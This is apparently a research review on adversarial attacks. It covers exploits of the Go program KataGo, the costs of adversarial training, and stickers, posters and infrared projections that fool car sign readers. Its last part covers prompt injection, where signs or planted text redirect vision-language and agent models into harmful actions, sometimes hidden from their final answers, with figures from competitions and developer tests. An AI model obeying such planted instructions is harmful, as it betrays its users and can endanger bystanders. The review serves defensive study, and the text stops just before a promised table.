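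KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 the retrained network, playing without any search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

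In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was the developers' own method of adding positions from known attacks to KataGo's training, which had by then continued for much longer. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table shows how attackers trained against each finished defence performed. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the same work.

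| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, practice on attack positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same network | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such practice | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same network, newly developed attacker | 81% | 512 |
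| The same network and attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

None of the three defences stopped new attackers from winning often, usually with a variation on the same encirclement. Human players find these variations easy to handle. The newly developed attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

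The defences did make KataGo harder to attack, and extra search made most attacks less effective. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. Their obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Faster ways of finding attacks may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that looks for situations in which a game-playing program blunders, without training an attacker first.

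The KataGo case disproves the general claim that enough ordinary skill makes a system hard to exploit. KataGo's makers had improved it far beyond human level before anyone found an attack that an amateur would have noticed. Still, Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their attacker could also practise against KataGo without limit, which would not be possible against many real systems.

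### Training on attacks and what it costs

The developers' response to the Go attacks is a form of adversarial training, which means training a system on attacked inputs along with their correct answers. For pictures, the usual version repeats two steps. The trainer first searches for the small change to each training picture that hurts the network most, then adjusts the network to judge the changed picture correctly. In symbols, ordinary training reduces the average of L(x, y), the network's loss on picture x with correct label y. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of

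max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε

The network learns to resist changes up to size ε, which the trainer chooses, but slightly larger changes may still fool it. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on defending against small changes by 2019, but apart from this training, Ford and colleagues knew of no defence whose benefit an outside group had confirmed.

Two recent studies of language models report better results than the Go experiments. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. This reduced the success rates of three established attack methods that adapt to their target from 45–62% against the original model to 7–25% against the trained one. *GPT-Red* (2026) used a similar contest to protect models from prompt injection, and the models' resistance rose fairly steadily on tests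 kept out of training.

These results show that a defence can work against attacks it was not trained on. But they are hard to compare with the Go results, which came from attackers that trained at length against the finished defence. KataGo also looked secure until its attacker had trained for longer. An attack that succeeds 7% of the time is still a serious threat if the attacker can try again.

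Adversarial training can also make a system worse at its ordinary job. In Ford and colleagues' study, an adversarially trained network was right on 55.3% of photographs with severely altered contrast, compared with 85.7% for a network with ordinary training. It also did much worse on pictures with heavy artificial fog, although its average over all 15 kinds of distortion in the benchmark improved. Adversarial training would therefore be a bad choice for a sign reader if fog is common and stickers are rare.

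One explanation is that ordinary networks use many weak clues that usually accompany the right answer. An attacker can fake such clues, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes harder to fool but loses some useful information. Go may be an exception, because every opponent is trying to make the program err. Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well in general and resisting attacks.

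### When hardening a model pays

If making a model harder to attack (hardening it) costs ordinary accuracy, a buyer needs to know how much accuracy is worth giving up. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple calculation. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The hardened model loses z in accuracy, so its error rate is e + z, and it errs at this same rate whether or not somebody is attacking. With c_n and c_a again standing for the harm from an ordinary error and an attacked one, the two models do equal harm when

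(1 − p)·e·c_n + p·c_a = (1 − p)·(e + z)·c_n + p·(e + z)·c_a

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to

z = (1 − e)·p

Hardening a model is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than attacks would. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and attackers target 1% of its decisions. Attacks can then lower its accuracy by at most 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not harden their models, because few face enough attacks to justify the lost accuracy.

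The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy that would still be worthwhile when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the example | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 points |
| Attackers target 0.1% of decisions | 0.095 points |
| Attackers target 10% of decisions | 9.5 points |
| An attacked error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one | 8.7 points |
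| Attacks on the ordinary model succeed 33% of the time | 0.28 points |
| Attacks on the hardened model still succeed 50% of the time | 0.51 points |

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that their least realistic assumption is that an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same. When a lender approves a bad loan by mistake, the borrower may repay some of it or the lender may recover it in court. A borrower who deceived the system may already have moved the money abroad, which can make the loss many times higher. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the hardened model in the example could lose 47 points of accuracy and still do less harm.

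Their assumptions about attackers' success rates favor hardening. They cite tests in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of a model succeeded at most a third of the time, whereas attackers with full knowledge always succeeded. The Go experiments suggest that a hardened model may also keep losing to attackers who adapt. Adjusting the assumptions to reflect either finding lowers the acceptable loss of accuracy, as the table shows.

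The attack share can grow once attackers find that fooling a model is profitable, so p should be the share that the ordinary model would face over its working life. The random checks of decisions that Raff and colleagues recommend put an upper limit only on the current share.

Whether hardening is worthwhile can also depend on the cost of training. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a hardened model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. Suppose hardening adds $1 million to the cost of the model in the original example and lowers its accuracy by 0.5 points. It then prevents a net 0.45 errors per 100 decisions. If each error costs $100, hardening saves 45 cents per decision and recovers the $1 million after about 2.2 million decisions. A large bank might make that many decisions quickly, but a small lender might replace the model first.

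A company can often lower p or s without hardening the model. Raff and colleagues suggest limiting who may use the system, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. In their view, hardening makes most sense after a thief has stolen the model or its data, or when the maker has to give customers a copy. They give the example of a virus scanner on a home computer, which attackers can take apart and study at leisure. Attackers can study a car's sign reader in much the same way if anyone can buy the car.

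## Altered road signs and vehicle cameras

Anyone who buys a car can test whether stickers on road signs fool its sign reader, but a misread sign does harm only if the rest of the car's software, and often a driver as well, fails to correct the error. Few experiments test whether an attack gets past these checks. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and recognition software of automated vehicles and named limited real-world testing as one of the field's main gaps.

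### From the camera image to the brake

A car's camera takes 10 to 30 pictures a second. In each picture, a program called a detector marks the areas that look like signs and gives each a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the detections of one sign across successive pictures, and typically keeps the sign for up to three seconds if the detector loses it. Some cars compare the result with a map or data from other sensors. Planning software decides whether to slow down, and control software operates the brakes. In a car that only assists its driver, the software may just show a symbol on the dashboard.

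Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the previous stage's output, so an error at the start can carry through to the brakes. Carmakers can still stop a false reading at several steps.

| Step | What can stop a false reading | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A filter that blocks infrared light, which people cannot see | Filters add cost and weaken the camera in poor light, so many cars lack them |
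| Detection | A minimum confidence score | A good attack produces a high score |
| Tracking | A rule that a sign must appear in several pictures in a row | Some attacks work over a long stretch of road |
| Other sensors | A lidar unit that finds no object at that spot | Lidar can confirm that a board is there, but says little about what is printed on it |
| Map check | A stored list of signs and speed limits | The map may be missing or out of date |
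| Planning | A rule to ignore signs that make no sense on that road | Braking may still look like the cautious choice |
| Driver | A person who looks at the road | The driver may have stopped paying attention |

Most of these steps can only discard false detections. If the detector misses a real sign in every picture, the car needs a map or a driver to supply it. In a 2026 conference paper, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues warn that maps are often missing or outdated for new roads and construction zones. They also expect that a car that reads 20 km/h where its map gives 80 will probably brake, although they did not test this.

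### Hiding and appearing attacks

A *hiding attack* makes a system miss an object that is there, and an *appearing attack* makes it report an object that is not there. Other attacks make it mistake one sign for another, such as a stop sign for a speed limit sign. All of these attacks exploit the way a network recognises images. Writing a command on a sign for a language model to read is a different kind of attack, a form of prompt injection.

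Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, credit Eykholt and colleagues (2018) with the first study of how well sign-recognition networks withstand attack. Eykholt's group misled a network by putting printed black-and-white stickers on traffic signs. They calculated which patterns would cause the most errors under realistic physical conditions.

Eykholt's group also attacked object detectors, which must find a sign in a wider scene before labelling it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give the attack's reported success rate as 63.5% against the detector it was designed for, but 18.9% against other detectors. The lower figure is more relevant to commercial cars because carmakers keep their software secret, so an attacker would normally have to design the sticker on a public detector and hope that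 it also works on the car.

### Thirty tests on four car models

Wang and Xie's group, which is not the one that attacked KataGo, tested how often such stickers work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models and agreed with the makers not to say which models they were. The four are among these five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

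The researchers used hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. They took three published attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022), and designed each one on two different public detectors, which gave six versions. They tested every version against every function, running each of the 30 combinations three times.

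None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Against the original detectors, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, either before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed-limit sign. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

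| Function | Attack versions that worked | Does the car store signs it has detected? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average success rate reported in the original papers was 51.6% against detectors other than the ones used to design the attacks. Jia's attack had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had also worked on one commercial car of an undisclosed model, but it failed in all 30 of its runs on these four cars.

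An attacker who picked a car and a sticker at random would thus nearly always fail. But an attacker who owned Car 2 could try all six stop-sign versions in an afternoon, find the two that worked every time, and use them against other cars of the same model. That attacker's success rate on stop signs would be close to 100%, so the overall rate of 6.67% is a poor measure of the danger to owners of Car 2. The two working versions came from Eykholt's and Zhao's attacks, which had succeeded less than half the time on unfamiliar detectors in the original papers, so at least one commercial function was easier to fool than the research models.

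With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight. A few of the 28 failures could therefore be attacks that sometimes work, and the two perfect scores could come from attacks that sometimes fail. Wang and colleagues considered 30 runs per combination but calculated that this would take at least 10 hours per car, during which the light would change. They doubt that a few more runs would have changed the results, because the detector gets many chances to read the sign in each approach.

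Their estimate that the findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023 is less well supported. It counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, although the researchers tested one model from each of only four brands. If Toyota, the largest of the five, was the brand they left out, the other four account for only about 19%.

### Sign memory

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues tested what the cars do after detecting a sign. They parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Car 1 did not keep the sign in memory, but the other three models still had it after a minute, far longer than an ordinary tracker keeps an object, and cleared it only when they passed that place.

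Sign memory helps drivers in ordinary traffic, for example when a lorry blocks the camera's view just before a junction. It also means that an attack meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

Suppose a car has 20 such moments as it approaches, and the attack has the same chance q of working at each, independently of the others. Then

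chance of hiding a real sign = q²⁰

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − q)²⁰

An attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden throughout only 12% of approaches, while one that creates a false sign 5% of the time at each moment makes it appear at least once on 64% of them. To succeed on half of all approaches, a hiding attack needs a 96.6% chance of working at each moment, while an attack that creates a false sign needs 3.4%.

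The moments are not independent. Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments always succeeded or failed together, the chances per approach would be the same as the chances per moment, 90% for hiding and 5% for appearing. The true chances per approach probably lie between these figures and those for independent moments, which gives a range of 12–90% for hiding and 5–64% for appearing.

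Wang and colleagues use a more general formula that allows the chance to vary with distance. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and needs time t to store the sign. It then has m = d/(v·t) moments in which to do so. If researchers divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each,

hiding = the product of all fᵢ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − the product of all (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

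They measured the three hiding attacks outdoors, using printed stop signs and the public detectors the attacks were designed for. They then applied the formula to speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per picture | Success in the weakest 5-metre stretch | Calculated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
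| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Eykholt's stickers hid the sign from the detector almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres the detector found it in nine pictures out of ten. A car that remembers the signs it has detected can still pick up the sign at that range, and it needs to do so only once. The average over all distances doesn't show this weakness in the attack.

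Zhao's group had also published an appearing attack. On the detector used to design both attacks, it succeeded in individual images only about a third as often as their hiding attack. With sign memory included, the formula gives the appearing attack the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. The gap is wider on six other detectors, at 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

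Sign memory can't be the whole reason the rooftop attacks failed. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it does not store signs, and the only car that any attack defeated, Car 2, does store them. Wang and colleagues call the memory "one potential major factor" and acknowledge that they cannot inspect the software to check.

The formula also suggests that hiding attacks may be more effective on a road than they appeared in the rooftop tests. Wang and colleagues drove slowly for safety, at the highest speed the parking structure allowed. A car at 5 mph takes six times as long to cover the same distance as a car at 30 mph, so it has six times as many moments to store the sign. If there are 20 moments at 30 mph, there are 120 at 5 mph, and the chance of hiding the sign with a 90% attack drops from 12% to about three in a million.

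### Newer attacks on sign readers

If sign memory makes false signs easier to produce, appearing attacks should do much better on real cars than the hiding attacks did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested one such attack on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or advertising but that sign-recognition systems classify as traffic signs. In each scenario, they drove the car past a poster ten times, with the poster straight ahead or to one side, while an observer in the back seat watched the car's displays for a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared. The false sign appeared in 97% of the runs.

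The two groups used different cars and attacks, so sign memory is not the only possible reason for the gap between 97% and 6.67%. Ma's posters also fooled a public detector in an average of 83.3% of individual pictures taken outdoors with a camera like those on a self-driving system. The lowest average was 47.8%, for the false stop sign at night, and even that would be plenty for a car that needs only one detection.

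The posters fooled some people as well as machines. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether images contained a real sign of the relevant type, 21% said yes for the posters, compared with 90% for ordinary signs.

Zimmer and his colleagues projected infrared patterns onto road signs. People can't see the patterns, but a camera without an infrared filter records them. The equipment cost less than $50. They tested five kinds of attack, including making a network read a speed limit as higher or lower, read a stop sign as a speed limit, or miss a sign. With a stationary camera indoors, all ten patterns of each kind worked. Outdoors, at about 1,000 lux, 80% to 100% of them worked. From a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, the attacks fooled the network in 79.8% to 99.4% of pictures, depending on the attack and the speed.

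The researchers had trained these networks themselves, and none was a carmaker's sign reader. Daylight also severely weakens the attack. In computer simulations with German signs, the success rate for making a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign fell from 76% in near darkness to about 1% at 5,000 lux. Ma's group measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, and the rooftop tests took place at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Infrared projection is therefore mainly a threat at dusk, at night or indoors.

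Sign memory would also make attacks that hide signs less effective. At 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 85.7% of pictures, but by the 20-moment calculation it would keep a sign hidden on only about 5% of approaches. For attacks that change one sign into another, the result depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory, which Wang and colleagues did not resolve.

Zimmer and colleagues also tested defences. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate only from 95% to 63%. A detector built to spot infrared patterns did better, with an F1 score (which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%. But it is designed for one kind of attack, so a carmaker would need another defence against posters.

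Other recent work tries to make stickers harder to notice or usable against more systems. Ji and colleagues confined their patches to the edge of the sign, because drivers look mainly at the number or symbol in the middle. They report success rates of up to 90% against four kinds of sign-recognition network, and they photographed printed versions from several distances and angles. The 90% is their best result, not an average, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.67% from the rooftop.

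Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed patches using two detectors at once so that the patches would also work on others. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. On a standard collection of photographs, a detector not used in the design scored 56.9 when a plain grey patch covered part of each object and 32.1 with the attack patch. The patch clearly transfers, but the score doesn't measure the share of signs or pedestrians that a car would miss. The researchers also placed printed patches in real scenes but show the results as pictures, without a success rate.

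### Attacks on several sensors at once

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar and radar, which is called sensor fusion. Different sensors rarely make the same mistake by chance, but a single attack may fool all of them, as with the three payment checks.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two earlier attacks on such systems. In 2021, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed objects that evaded every camera-and-lidar detector they tested. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues interfered only with the lidar signal and compromised all eight recognition programs in their study, including some that also used a camera. An attacker therefore doesn't always need a separate attack for each sensor.

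Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied an attacker who gives a car's camera and lidar matching evidence of an object that doesn't exist. They took 400 street scenes from KITTI, a standard collection of recorded driving data, and inserted a false car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead in both the camera image and the lidar data. The recognition program reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. It reported 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians.

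The researchers edited the data directly instead of attacking a physical sensor. They copied the cars and pedestrians from other scenes in the same collection, so the program received data much like that from a real object and processed it as designed. The result shows that the program has no defence once both sensors supply convincing data, but not that somebody at the roadside could make them supply it. That person would have to keep two false signals lined up, within the same scan of about a tenth of a second, while the car moved towards them. The 85.5% success rate applies only to an attacker who has already solved this problem, which is the hardest part of the attack.

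### From a misread sign to a crash

Ma's group used a driving simulator to test whether a false stop sign makes an automated car stop. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with the group's own poster, but never with posters from two earlier attacks. The group attributes the difference mainly to distance. In outdoor tests, the detector recognised their poster as a stop sign from 30 metres away, but recognised one of the older posters only from about 15 metres, which was too late to affect the car's decision.

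In their tests on commercial cars, Wang's and Ma's groups both judged success by what the car displayed, and neither tested whether it would brake. A driver can still stop at a stop sign that the dashboard fails to show, or ignore a 5 km/h limit that it shows on a motorway. The danger is greater in cars that respond to signs automatically, because a false stop sign or a very low limit could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision.

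For a hidden stop sign, several more things have to go wrong before anyone is hurt. Suppose an attack hides the sign from the car on 12% of approaches, the driver also overlooks it in 10% of those cases, another road user is in the way 5% of the time, and half of those encounters end in a collision. The chance of a crash is then

0.12 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0003

or three in 10,000 approaches. Apart from the 12%, which comes from the 20-moment example, these figures are invented, but they show where the risk could change. Without a driver, the second factor disappears and the risk rises tenfold, to three in 1,000. If the car also has an accurate map that lists the stop sign, the risk falls almost to zero. An attacker can raise the third factor by choosing a busy junction.

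A sticker also stays in place after the attacker leaves. Under the example's assumptions, one sticker would be expected to cause three crashes if 1,000 driverless cars with the same sign reader and no map passed it. But the first crash or near miss might lead someone to inspect the sign, and a visible sticker is easier to find than a flaw in software.

None of these experiments attacked a working driverless taxi. Such vehicles often check camera readings against lidar, radar and detailed maps, so the 97% from dashboard displays can't be assumed to apply to them. But not every automated car has those checks. Ji and colleagues describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving as relying purely on cameras, and a vehicle without a driver has nobody to notice the real sign. Khan and Hasan cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles that US regulators had recorded by May 2024, but the total doesn't show whether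 an attack contributed to any of them.

A better test would drive complete vehicles past altered signs on a closed track at normal speeds and record how often they brake for a false sign or drive through a real stop sign. Any limit on errors under attack should apply to these outcomes, with separate limits for hiding and appearing attacks. If a rule allowed attackers to fool the detector in up to 5% of pictures, a car with sign memory would very rarely miss a real sign, but by the 20-moment calculation, a false sign could still appear on 64% of approaches.

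## Written instructions that redirect language models

A language model might obey a sentence painted on a wall, unlike a network that only recognises road signs, because its makers train it to follow written instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by getting a model to obey text it was only supposed to read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will read it later, such as in an email, a web page or a CV.

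### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises email. Its software joins the company's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. As David C explains, nothing in this process separates instructions from data. A sentence in a stranger's email can therefore affect the model's output in the same way as a sentence from the company.

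Databases have a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare. Language models have no equivalent fix. Developers can label outside text as data, train the model to give priority to the company's instructions, or scan for suspicious passages. Each measure makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

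The harm depends on what the model can do. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send emails, run code or click buttons. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Signs that redirected drones and a robotic vehicle

Some researchers now use vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to decide what a drone or vehicle should do next. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written sign in the camera's view could redirect such a model. They used InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

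The researchers gave the models three tasks using images. In the first, the model had to choose a safe rooftop for a drone to land on, and the sign was on an unsafe one. In the second, a research driving agent called DriveLM had to use six camera pictures to choose a manoeuvre, and the sign was meant to make it choose a dangerous one. In the third, the model had to find a particular police car from a drone, and the text was on a different car. The attacker could query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, but not its internal workings. A program searched for text and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene, and the researchers then tested them on new pictures.

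They also printed signs for a real robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, new pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving, new pictures | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
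| Finding a police car, new pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often made the attacker's preferred mistake even when no sign was present, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points to its errors in the driving task. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without the sign, so the sign caused nearly all of its errors. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision, but its command was still to move the robotic vehicle forward. The robotic-vehicle figures count the models' commands in response to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions.

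In a further test, the model's decisions controlled a simulated drone in flight. The drone always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign, but when a neighbouring, debris-covered roof had a sign, it landed there in 92% of runs.

These attacks took some preparation. In the landing task, the best text in plain black and white redirected GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% when the program also chose the colours. Designing each sign for a single known camera view raised the success rate to 84%, but those signs worked on only 48% of new views. The attacker therefore needs a way to test signs on the model, and gains more from a sign that works in many conditions than from one made for a single view.

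The study doesn't show that anyone can redirect a car on the road this way. Burbano and colleagues tested no commercial car, and they give no evidence that cars on sale use such models to choose their manoeuvres. They do mention that several commercial drone controllers can run off-the-shelf models like the two they tested.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred, so a success rate per attempt may greatly understate the risk. The calculation is the same as for a false road sign that has to fool a car only once. With k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

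1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each written instruction has a 1% chance of redirecting a model, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, a developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%.

Attempts are rarely independent, because an agent may be easy to redirect in one task and very hard to redirect in another. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in a tenth of tasks and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is only about 10%, roughly the chance that the task is vulnerable. In general, if task i has a success rate of sᵢ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − sᵢ)ᵏ over all tasks. This is never higher than the chance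 for independent attempts with the same average success rate. However, an attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable can choose one of them and is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts.

Learning raises an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker starts with a 1% success rate per attempt and doubles it after every ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts is 79%, compared with 33% without learning.

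In a test of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

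### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. When the researchers reran a selection of the attacks, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

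The overall success rate in that study is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The two figures evidently use different denominators or weights, and a reader who knew only one could misjudge the risk by a factor of almost four.

A later competition tested only indirect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Gray Swan ran the competition, and the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those tested, co-wrote the paper. To limit bias, the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

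To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not have to ask the organisers to judge every attempt, and they did so for only 67,634. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those judged.

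Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the participants as a group neither ran out of working attacks nor became noticeably more effective. A few skilled people, however, had a disproportionate influence on the results. Some attacks worked in as many as 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for attacks of this type. The bound does not cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent, because the competition allowed only one exchange. The organisers also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which a company using the same models might leave on.

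### Developers' figures by number of attempts

VentureBeat singled out Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 because, unlike other developers' reports, it gave separate results for each kind of work an agent does. Anthropic published similar figures in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how it tested the model.

Gray Swan built a benchmark with British and American government institutes and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that people found in 28 scenarios, and the attacks were selected because they worked on a range of models. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and competitors' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at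 30.4% and 43.9%.

Anthropic also used Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that improves its methods as it goes. In the coding tests, Shade developed attacks against earlier models in 40 scenarios, then used them on Opus 5 in the same scenarios. In the computer-use tests, where the agent works with a screen and mouse, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios. It had 200 attempts per scenario in both sets of tests. The results were measured without Anthropic's added safeguards. The table compares them with the results expected if each attempt were independent and succeeded at the average rate.

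| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, shared benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, shared benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shared benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
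| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in the coding and computer-use tests, but Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios and in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts came from that one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. The risk is therefore serious for a company whose work resembles that scenario but may be small for one whose work resembles the other 13, a difference that can't be seen in the rate per attempt.

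Anthropic uses safeguard programs called probes to inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The next table shows how well these safeguards worked for Opus 5 with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The last two columns give the attack success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

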